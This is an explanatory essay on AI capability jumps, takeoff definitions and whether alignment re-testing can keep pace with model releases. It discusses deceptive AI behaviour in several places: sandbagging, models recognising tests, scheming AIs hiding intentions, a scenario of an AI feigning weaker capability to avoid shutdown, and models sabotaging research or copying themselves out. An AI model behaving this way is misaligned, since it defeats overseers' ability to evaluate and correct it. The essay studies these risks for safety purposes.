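# Capability jumps in AI and the time needed to re-test alignment

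## Sudden, fast and short: three meanings of rapid progress, and what re-testing involves

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Developers cannot observe alignment directly, so they infer it from tests, from watching the model at work and from investigating its behaviour. Their findings apply to the version they examined. Once they train that version further or replace it with a stronger one, they need new evidence. Revalidation means testing the new version, retraining it where it fails, and investigating the result.

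Sometimes a new system is much more capable than the earlier trend would have predicted. Researchers call this a discontinuity, or a jump, and many have treated it as a danger sign in itself. For alignment, a jump matters if people rely on the new system, or build its successor, before anyone has checked it and found evidence that it is aligned. A very large jump may do little harm if the developer keeps the system contained and spends a year checking it, while ordinary progress can do a lot of harm if a stronger model arrives every six weeks and a proper check takes twelve.

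At least one developer, OpenAI, has begun to describe the problem in similar terms. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company slowed the training of its newest models, and concludes that the ability to understand, align and secure such models has to stay ahead of what they can do.

### Three things under one word

By 2020, people debating AI risk were using "discontinuity" for three different things, and some of them had begun to separate the meanings. A break in the trend is a sharp departure from the curve of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, from a project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures such a break by how many years early the progress arrived. A steep slope is a high rate of progress, which may have been just as high for a decade. Short calendar time means that few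 days or months separate two important events, such as the first clear warning and the first dangerous system, or one model and its successor. Slope and calendar time are easy to confuse, but elapsed time equals the size of the gain divided by the rate, so a small gain takes little time even at a modest rate.

Growth can speed up suddenly and still be slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, found from estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, that it doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, whereas every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. Growth had sped up more than fourfold, but it was still only about 0.07 per cent a year, and people had some forty generations to adjust. Estimates for so remote a period are rough, but the example does not need them to be exact.

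Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives generative adversarial networks (GANs) as an example of fast progress without a sudden jump. GANs learn to make images by competing against a second network that tries to spot the fakes. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper added small improvements and more computation to the one before, and no project leapt ahead of the others. This was quick progress for a technology, but four years is ample time to test any one version of it.

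The time between models can be short even when progress is neither sudden nor fast, as when a developer releases a mildly improved model soon after the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards (developers' reports on their tests of new models), called a new Anthropic model "moderately more capable" than the old one. A step of that size doesn't break the trend, and the trend need not be steep. But if the step comes a few weeks after the last, testers have had only those weeks to do their work.

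Smooth progress can also be alarmingly fast. The researcher Tom Davidson forecast that AI would go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

Which of these meanings matters depends on the worry. Breaks in the trend matter most if the fear is that one company or government will gain an unbeatable lead, since a break can put one project far ahead of everyone else. All of the meanings matter to someone who fears that the world will miss the warning signs. A sharp break might alert people, possibly too late, whereas when progress is slow and smooth, people get used to each change and stop noticing.

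Alignment also raises the question of whether feedback arrives soon enough for developers to correct course during development. This depends mostly on how much calendar time they have. A developer that needs two months to find and fix a fault cannot do it in one, even if progress is smooth. However, smooth progress leaves developers with AI systems nearly as capable as the newest ones. These could take over part of the testing and repair, so that developers would be able to correct more in a month than they used to.

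### How earlier writers defined takeoff

Much of the older literature uses the term "takeoff", usually for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett's 2020 survey of the terms, Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers a chance to test gradually stronger systems.

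In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed using economic doublings instead. He defined takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling in some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. This measures how abruptly growth accelerates. Kokotajlo was looking for historical precedents for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, and the thousand-year doubling before 3000 BC qualifies by the same four-to-one ratio. The measure can mislead about AI as well. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that years of gradual technical progress may barely show in world output while AI is a small part of the economy, and then growth appears to jump.

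Barnett preferred the word "continuous" for a scenario in which AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. He stressed that continuous progress can still be fast, and he thought speed mattered less than whether a single project breaks away from the trend. He hoped that continuous progress would let developers deal with faults as they arise, but they can do so only if they have the time. He acknowledged that, under his definition, whether something counts as a break depends on which trend one extends. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

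The vocabulary has confused people inside the field too. Raemon, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that "slow" had come to mean smooth, when a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than a sudden one. If AI improves smoothly, AI systems start contributing to AI research earlier and speed it up.

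The closest precedent for the comparison with checking time is *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme. It proposes measuring takeoff by how much alignment work humanity can do during it. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do three hundred days' work in three days, and a takeoff that seems frighteningly short in calendar time might be manageable. A commenter objected that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that people's output in a crisis is hard to predict, as production in the Second World War showed.

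This is a good objection to any attempt to budget time for aligning superintelligence in general. Revalidating one particular model is a smaller job with a list of tests, a start date and a finish date, so one can time it. Deciding how much checking is enough still takes judgement.

### What revalidation consists of

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can examine some of them before training ends. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such examination. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and had a model grade them for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The versions sampled included two partly trained checkpoints and the final one.

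A developer needs a measure of how much a model has changed since its last test to judge whether the results still apply. One such measure is effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy bases its forecast on this measure. Another is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Growth in either measure can be expressed as a doubling time. A developer can then set a safety buffer, the amount of growth it allows before it stops trusting its last evaluation.

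The model's setting also changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three settings. In research, staff contain models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, the company uses the model while testing its alignment and monitoring it closely. In external deployment, the safeguards must deal with misuse and misalignment at scale. A model can therefore do real work and cause real damage well before its public release.

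Revalidation usually starts with the developer running the existing tests on the new model and comparing the results with those of its predecessors. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various alignment measures in its automated behavioural audit, which uses AI systems to probe a model's conduct across many situations. Such comparisons are quick to read, but they miss any fault the old tests can't detect, and a stronger model may have faults that its predecessors were too weak to show.

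*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Limited internal use brought out failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model further, partly to make it better at remembering instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can halt a session. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, OpenAI judged the remainder to be of low severity, and it restored limited access. The replay is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a model does not always repeat an act in a reconstructed setting and OpenAI was evaluating its own fix.

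Retraining produces a different model, which also needs testing. The developer should repeat the tests the old version passed as well as the one it failed, because training that removes one fault can introduce another. Developers may be tempted to skip this step when the change is small.

Tests on a fixed list find the faults that somebody thought to look for. In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden goals or unwanted tendencies without knowing in advance what they are. In practice developers combine the two. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 drew on reports from people who had tried the model, automated monitoring of its internal use, a review of its training data and an automated behavioural audit. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 combined the same four kinds of evidence. The Opus 4.8 assessment also compared the model with other companies' models using an auditing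 tool called Petri. Developers monitor real use partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which makes a good score weaker evidence of its usual behaviour.

Third-party evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer, may also test the model. One example is METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. These evaluators bring independence, but they rely on the developer for access to the right version. Mowshowitz notes that METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, one that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Findings from such a test still have some value, but someone has to argue that they apply to the released version.

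That argument belongs in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, expects a full one to run to hundreds of pages. A safety case's conclusion applies to a particular system in a particular environment, so a change to either means checking again which parts of the argument still hold.

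### What can run in parallel and what has to wait

Much of this work can happen in parallel. Separate teams can run separate tests on the same checkpoint, an outside evaluator can work alongside them, and reviewers can read the training data while the model is still training. Staff can draft the safety case before the last results come in. More people and computers help with all of this.

Other steps have to happen in order. Developers have to find a fault before they can retrain the model to remove it, and retrain the model before they can test the repaired version. They cannot base a new test on a failure in use until that failure has happened, and they can make the final judgement only after finishing the steps it relies on. Observation also takes time. If a model's tasks run for days or weeks, a developer who wants to see how it behaves towards the end of one has to let it run that long.

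Revalidation time is the calendar time from the first version of a changed model to evidence of alignment that applies to it. It is the total duration of the steps done in sequence, counting only the longest of any done in parallel. In an invented example, three sets of tests take five, eight and ten days. If the developer runs them in parallel, it has all the results on day 10, and doubling the staff on the five-day tests would not change that date. If the tests reveal a fault, and retraining takes a week and retesting another ten days, the developer has evidence about the repaired model on day 27. If the second round reveals another fault that takes as long to fix and retest, the date moves to day 44.

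The last quantity is the cadence, the interval between successive models, training stages or releases. If the cadence were 30 days, this developer would have the next model while still retraining the current one for the second time.

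## Theory: comparing the speed of progress with the time checking takes

A developer that produces a new model every 30 days and needs 44 days to check one is falling behind. This may not matter much if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, because evidence about a nearly identical model still has some value. A fair comparison has to account for how much stronger a model can get before the old evidence stops applying to it, as the inequality below does. The inequality is an illustration, not an established method, and the durations in its example are invented.

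### How long evidence lasts

Suppose a developer has just finished examining a model, and capability doubles every D days from then on. After t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). With a safety buffer of M, the developer trusts its evidence until capability reaches M times the level it examined. Setting 2^(t/D) equal to M and solving for t gives L, the number of days the evidence lasts:

L = D × log2(M)

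The logarithm converts the buffer into doublings. A buffer of 4 is two doublings, so the evidence lasts for twice the doubling time. Revalidation keeps up if the time it takes, R, is no longer than L, the time the evidence lasts.

With M = 4, L is 414 days if capability doubles every 207 days (about seven months), 244 days if it doubles every 122 days (about four months), and 178 days if it doubles every 89 days (about three months). Researchers have measured doubling times in this range for recent AI.

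Suppose the developer goes through three rounds of testing and retraining, each with 7 days of testing and 14 of retraining, and then audits the finished model for 28 days. R is then 3 × 21 + 28 = 91 days. At a doubling time of 89 days, L is 178 days, which leaves 87 to spare. At a doubling time of 45 days, L is 90 days and the developer is one day short, which doesn't matter in practice. At a doubling time of 30 days, L is 60 days and the developer is 31 days short, even without a jump in capability.

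The buffer matters as much as the doubling time:

| Doubling time D | L if M = 2 | L if M = 4 | L if M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 207 days | 414 days | 621 days |
| 122 days | 122 days | 244 days | 366 days |
| 89 days | 89 days | 178 days | 267 days |
| 45 days | 45 days | 90 days | 135 days |

A more cautious developer with a buffer of 2 would already be too slow at a doubling time of 89 days, while one with a buffer of 8 would still finish checking in time at 45 days. Doubling the buffer always adds exactly one doubling time (D days), so it adds less time when progress is faster.

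The condition R ≤ L is also lenient, because it is sufficient only if a new check is always about to finish. In practice, developers start checks at intervals. Results for a version arrive R days after that version exists, and the developer has to rely on them until the next check finishes. If checks start I days apart, the developer needs R + I ≤ L. For a single team that finishes one check before starting another, I equals R, so in the example L must be at least 182 days, but at a doubling time of 89 days it is 178. The team can make up the difference by overlapping its checks or by pausing training while a check runs.

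### Jumps and steep slopes

A jump uses up part of the buffer at once. If a single step multiplies capability by J, the rest of the buffer lasts L = D × log2(M/J) days. With M = 4, a step that doubles capability halves L. A sixfold step exceeds the buffer, so the old evidence doesn't cover the new model and L is zero whatever the doubling time is.

AI Impacts' scale measures a jump by how long it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A sixfold jump is about 2.6 doublings, which equals about 535 days of progress at a doubling time of 207 days, but only 230 days at a doubling time of 89 days. The jump therefore looks like a much bigger break in the slower trend, even though it invalidates the old evidence just as completely in both.

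Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes a steep slope from a true step, in which a quantity goes from one value to another with nothing in between. The two look alike from a distance, but a steep slope has intermediate systems, such as models that have some tendency to deceive people but are bad at it. Developers who keep testing for deception could notice the tendency growing and stop development. They would also have more than one attempt at alignment, and might use an aligned system to help align its successor.

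A pause can achieve more on a steep slope than at a true step. Capability rises with training, and the developer decides how fast to train, so on a steep slope it can save a checkpoint halfway up, stop there and examine it for 91 days. This in effect lengthens D. A true step has no halfway checkpoint, so a pause beforehand only produces more evidence about the weaker system.

A reader of Kulveit's argument objected that developers build separate models, not a continuum, and that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a step by any ordinary standard. The objection seems right, and it makes the size of the step between examined versions more important than whether the underlying curve is continuous. Developers need a limit on how steep the curve can get. Mathematicians call this condition Lipschitz continuity. It is stronger than continuity, and nobody can guarantee it for AI.

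### Which capability to measure, and how large the buffer is

The inequality uses a single number for capability, but different measures of capability give different doubling times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, thinks progress may be smooth on some measure that people identify only afterwards and still look sudden on the measures they care about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account on Astral Codex Ten of his debate with Paul Christiano, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

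With a buffer of 4, both of those years fit inside it, so evidence gathered at an IQ of 66 would formally still apply at 200. No careful developer would accept that, so M can't be one fixed number. It has to be smaller wherever a modest gain makes new kinds of action possible.

Yudkowsky's main precedent, the evolution of human intelligence, supports the same conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first change was unremarkable, but the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could release much unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he expects it to grow smoothly. He added that features nobody is optimising often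 change quickly.

This answer works well for usefulness but is less reassuring for alignment, because developers don't set out to make models good at recognising tests or hiding their intentions. By Christiano's own reasoning, these abilities are among the most likely to jump while the headline measure rises steadily. A developer would do well to track them separately and use whichever gives the shortest L.

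The buffer of 4 is an assumption, and measuring the true buffer would require a different kind of study from measuring D. Researchers would apply the same alignment method to a series of increasingly strong models and find the growth factor at which results from one model stop predicting results from a later one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to proposing this in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that developers can learn a lot from seeing which alignment methods keep working as models grow. He also roughly estimates that the length of tasks models can do quadruples every year. At that rate, with a buffer of 4, evidence would last about a year.

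One commenter replied to Barak that capability techniques are rumoured to 
often work at small scale but fail at large scale, and that alignment techniques could do the same. The commenter also pointed to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Models often look fine under light training pressure and get worse as it increases. Barak agreed that developers have to keep measuring, but he expected them to notice when models got worse. Even then, a buffer measured this way would reflect only faults that somebody eventually found.

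### When the clock starts

A company can finish testing a model before its public release and still have used it unchecked for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three reasons why testing before release is not enough. Thieves may steal the model, and employees may misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, which could happen even during training.

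METR still considers testing before release necessary. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well. It also wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. METR points out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can withdraw a model from the public or tell its staff to stop using it, but the trained model can still be stolen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, likewise recommends that companies evaluate models before internal use, specifically with tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not set) and for whether the company could control the model.

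Whether revalidation finishes on time depends on which date it is measured against. Suppose a model is capable enough that the old evidence no longer covers it. Its first version exists on day 0, staff start using it on day 20, revalidation finishes on day 91, and the company releases it on day 100. Revalidation finishes nine days before release, but by then staff have relied on an unchecked model for 71 days. If the model can do damage in training, the exposure is the full 91 days.

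The start of internal use is the latest defensible deadline for testing alignment, because from then on a misaligned model may have access to the company's code and may be helping to build its successor. The deadline has to be earlier if the model works with real tools during training. The release date makes more sense as a deadline for testing the risk of public misuse, because the public can't misuse a model before it has access to it.

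Assessors could also work on a fixed schedule instead of model by model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes a plan for periodic assessments of the loss-of-control risk at each company as a whole. These could cover models that the public never sees, but the interval between assessments counts against L. With a doubling time of 89 days, a buffer of 4 lasts 178 days, so an assessment every six months would leave a gap however quickly the assessors worked.

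### The case that people can fix faults as they arise

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett considered an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer correct it. One response is to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions. The other is to catch misbehaving systems and shut them down as they appear. He thought the second was promising if progress is continuous, because each new system would be only slightly more capable than those monitoring it. A failure would then look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's, than a sudden takeover.

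He made a broader case six years later. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer because people used them, noticed problems and changed the design. They say the same process made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also imagine people engineering each generation of their descendants to be more intelligent than the last. The final generation could easily overpower ordinary humans, but people would have had many earlier generations to learn from. The three are not neutral, since they founded Mechanize, which published the essay, and wrote it in answer to critics who say their work will destroy the world.

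Their precedents are sound, but all of them allowed plenty of time for trial and error. A human generation takes about twenty years to grow up, and GPT-1 and GPT-5 were seven years apart. These cases show that trial and error works when the trials are quick compared with the changes, but not how well it works when a new version arrives before anyone has finished testing the old one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano is more worried about time. He thinks AI will more likely take years than decades, and might take months, to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and that this speed makes alignment harder. He also accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time a failure would be irreversible.

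But Christiano argues that researchers can learn useful things before then, by building small-scale examples of alignment failures and studying deception in systems too weak to do much harm. Developers also keep training systems as their ability increases, so current AI training doesn't involve a single leap from weak to strong. He worries instead that companies will be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to use these opportunities. A developer may therefore skip the checks even when R is well below L.

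### The case that the evidence will not carry over

Other writers think these opportunities are worth much less than they appear. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that at some point an AI system will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment will not extend to them. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

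His explanation is that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, so almost any training pushes a system towards competence. Nothing similar pushes it towards the goals its developers prefer. Nearly any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against training it to accept shutdown. He cites evolution as a precedent, because it selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but humans invented condoms once they were clever enough to understand this.

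Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems to follow instructions in games, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions. Everything works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the system's left turn, the training against poor reasoning still holds, but the training to accept shutdown fails. OpenMind had run real tests and got good results, but on a weaker system. In the inequality, M is therefore close to 1 at the turn. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, L is close to zero however slowly capability is growing.

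Yudkowsky thinks that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is itself a drastic change of conditions. He expects some faults to appear only at that level, and thinks a fast gain could bring out many of them at once. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by Barnett and colleagues, he and Soares divide the future into "before" and "after". In the "before" period, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist correction, and engineers can test their ideas on it. Once an AI could do both, the ideas have to work the first time. They compare AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their captors when they mature, however slowly they grow.

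Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of power between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft falls within it, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it could not conquer anyone. AIs in that range would sometimes resist control and sometimes fail, and people would learn from the failures. Barak similarly argues that a scheming AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks people would be much more likely to see a series of failures of increasing size.

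A commenter on Barak's essay answered, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another response to the book, says Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques in today's world would kill everyone, and that their case does not depend on rapid progress. The important question is then how much a later world, with more experience of powerful AI, would differ from today's.

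The evidence so far can't settle this. The models that Barnett and colleagues cite for the success of trial and error were incapable of taking over the world, so their good behaviour doesn't show how a model capable of it would behave. But the essay is right that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligence is very hard to test. Soares concedes that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, which is inconvenient because today's sceptics may remain unconvinced until it's too late. He names things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance.

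*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The review traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it, and is mostly pessimistic. One commenter argued that developers can learn something from each generation of models as long as no leap between generations is too big, and said the main threat to this argument was AI that improves itself without human involvement. The review's author replied, in a paraphrase he admitted was uncharitable, that the absence of a left turn so far is a poor reason to expect there will never be one.

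### Too little time, or tests that cannot detect the fault

Much of this dispute is about whether the tests would reveal the fault at all, and a simple calculation separates that problem from having too little time. In the earlier example, each round of testing and retraining takes 21 days. Suppose each round has a probability p of revealing a particular fault, independently of the other rounds. The chance that the developer has found the fault after n rounds is then 1 − (1 − p)^n.

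With a buffer of 4 and a doubling time of 89 days, the developer has 178 days. If it sets aside 28 for the final audit, it has time for seven rounds. With a doubling time of 45 days, it has time for two. If p is one half, the chance of finding the fault is over 99 per cent with seven rounds and 75 per cent with two. If p is zero, the chance is zero however many rounds there are. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, which is optimistic, because a test that missed a fault once will often miss it again for the same reason.

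Barnett and Christiano in effect expect p to be reasonably high for serious faults, at least in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to be close to zero for the faults that matter most, because weaker systems either don't have them or hide them. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a schedule with R below L is not reassuring.

Another commenter on Barak's essay agreed that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but described a case in which this would be hard. Suppose that AIs above some level X can reliably hide their intentions, but could take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ from those that avoid detection. If Y is 64 times X, getting from X to Y takes six doublings, or 534 days at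 a doubling time of 89 days, and the developer's tests would detect no scheming during that time.

An AI can also make its doubling time look longer by hiding its abilities. The Astral Codex Ten account describes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. If the AI expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best plan is to act less capable for a year. Going from 200 to 800 is a factor of 4, so a developer with a buffer of 4 that knew the true doubling time would trust its evidence for that one year. If the developer relied on the AI's apparent progress instead, it would trust the evidence for longer.

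More time can still help with faults that existing tests can't detect, if researchers use it to invent tests that can. Soares thinks alignment is a normal problem of mastering a field, not one beyond human science, and that hardly anyone is working on the hard parts. Repeating the existing tests more often would not change that. The inequality measures only time for revalidation, not time for research.

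### When AI speeds up the research

So far D has been constant. It will shrink if AI systems take over more of AI research, and Davidson's three-year forecast comes from a model of this feedback. He thought AI that could do every human job would most likely need about ten thousand times as much effective compute as AI that could do a fifth of them, with a range from ten times to a billion times. A ten-thousandfold increase is a little over 13 doublings. Over three years, that is one about every 82 days, so with a buffer of 4 each round of evidence would last about 165 days. A developer that takes 91 days to check would keep up on average, though it would have to renew its evidence about seven times. But growth speeds up in Davidson's model, so evidence would last less than 165 days in the final year.

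The acceleration happens because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. In Davidson's example, he supposes that 20,000 skilled researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, or 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI can match human researchers, the easy improvements will be gone, so he assumes a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, each doing as much per day as one person. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson estimates about a month. If capability followed software at that rate, evidence with a buffer of 4 would last 60 days, and a 91-day revalidation would be far too slow.

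However, a hundred million researchers may spend most of their time waiting for the results of long training runs and for chips from factories that take years to build. Davidson models this with a formula from economics in which one parameter sets how easily one input can replace another. He takes a value of −0.5 from comparable parts of the economy, so a scarce input holds back the rest. If two inputs count equally and one stays fixed, an unlimited supply of the other raises output at most fourfold. He still expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them within one to twelve months.

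AI can speed up checking as well. Christiano argues that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. If R and D shrink by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and a developer that was keeping up still does. But some steps in checking may not get faster. Suppose that 21 of the 91 days can't be shortened, because the developer has to watch the model carry out long tasks and people have to weigh the results, and that AI can speed up the other 70. With a doubling time of 89 days and a buffer of 4, L starts at 178 days. If progress becomes four times as fast, L falls to about 44 days, and the developer has to do the 70 days' work three times as fast to finish it in 23. If progress becomes eight times as fast, L falls to about 22 days, which leaves little more than one day for the same work. Beyond about eight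 and a half times, L is shorter than the fixed 21 days, so the developer can't finish checking in time however much AI speeds up the other work.

Researchers have begun to test how much of an audit AI can take over. Developers also need evidence that the AI systems doing the checking are themselves aligned. Kulveit suggests using each checked model to help check the next. Christiano offers some support for this by arguing that in most fields verifying work is much easier than producing it. But the method requires a recently checked model. A developer that falls behind on checking has to choose between an older auditor, which may be too weak to find the new model's faults, and a newer one that nobody has checked.

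## Measured trends: how fast capability grows and how large the jumps are

To estimate how long its alignment evidence will stay valid, a developer needs to know how fast AI capabilities are growing and whether its newest model departed from that rate. Researchers have estimated both for recent AI, but their figures differ by a factor of two or more, depending on the measure and the years they include.

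### Stating a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results of applying this measure to 37 technological trends. Ten events each clearly advanced some metric by more than a century of progress on the earlier trend, and five more were worth between ten and a hundred years. Including less certain cases raises the count to 88 jumps from 63 events, since one invention can produce jumps on several metrics.

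These totals can't be used to estimate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous. But they show that very large jumps happen. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, improved the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

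A jump counts for fewer years when the earlier trend was steep. In the altitude records that AI Impacts (2015) compiled, a balloon's ascent to 4,000 metres in 1784 counts as a jump of 1,032 years. Pellets launched in 1957 got about five thousand times as far from the ground as the V-2 rocket of 1944, but that jump counts for only 35 years.

Whether a jump appears also depends on the curve used to extend the past trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if one extends the trend as a straight line or steady exponential growth. AI Impacts could make those jumps disappear by using a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

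### A jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the statistical method, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. Doing well on hard benchmarks raises a model's score, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

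The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. The data site Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A score of 160 does not represent twice the capability of a score of 80, and the index has no doubling time. A developer that used it would have to set its safety buffer in points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024 with a score of 130.0, and OpenAI's o1-preview followed on 12 September with 135.9, in the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is 5.9 points in 84 days. Whether it was a jump depends on the rate one compares it with:

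| Earlier or later rate | Points a year | Progress that 5.9 points equals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.8 years |
| Models without extended reasoning | 6 | 359 days |
| All leading models before April 2024 | 8 | 269 days |
| Leading models since September 2024 | 14 | 154 days |
| All leading models after April 2024 | 15 | 144 days |

The rates of 6 and 14 come from Epoch AI's comparison of non-reasoning models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rates of 8 and 15 come from its estimate of when progress sped up. o1-preview arrived more than a year and a half early on the slowest baseline and 60 days early on the fastest.

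The earlier rates are the right ones for judging whether o1-preview broke the trend. Nobody could have known the rate of 15 in September 2024, because Epoch calculated it from models that came later, and o1-preview itself helped to raise it. The later rate is better for a developer planning its next check, because the developer needs to know how fast models improve now.

Every figure in the table is well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call a jump substantial. That threshold suits a technology like shipbuilding, which developed over centuries. A gain worth 1.8 years is large in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

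The scores also have measurement error. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, runs from about 133 to 138, which is nearly as wide as the jump. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 122 in the one Globaia used in November 2026. Comparing scores from different editions could therefore create or hide a jump of nearly four points, or about three months of progress at the later rate.

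Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI built o1-preview, so no developer had to extend its evidence across that gap in 84 days. A series that tracks the world's best model can jump when a different company takes the lead, even if each company's own models improve steadily.

Anthropic's models offer a more direct example. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses its title to describe Claude Mythos Preview, which the company tested in spring 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line to its earlier leading models, rising at 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of extra progress. The jump was in Anthropic's strongest model and did not extend to everything the company made. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, scored only about one point above the same line.

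### METR's time horizons

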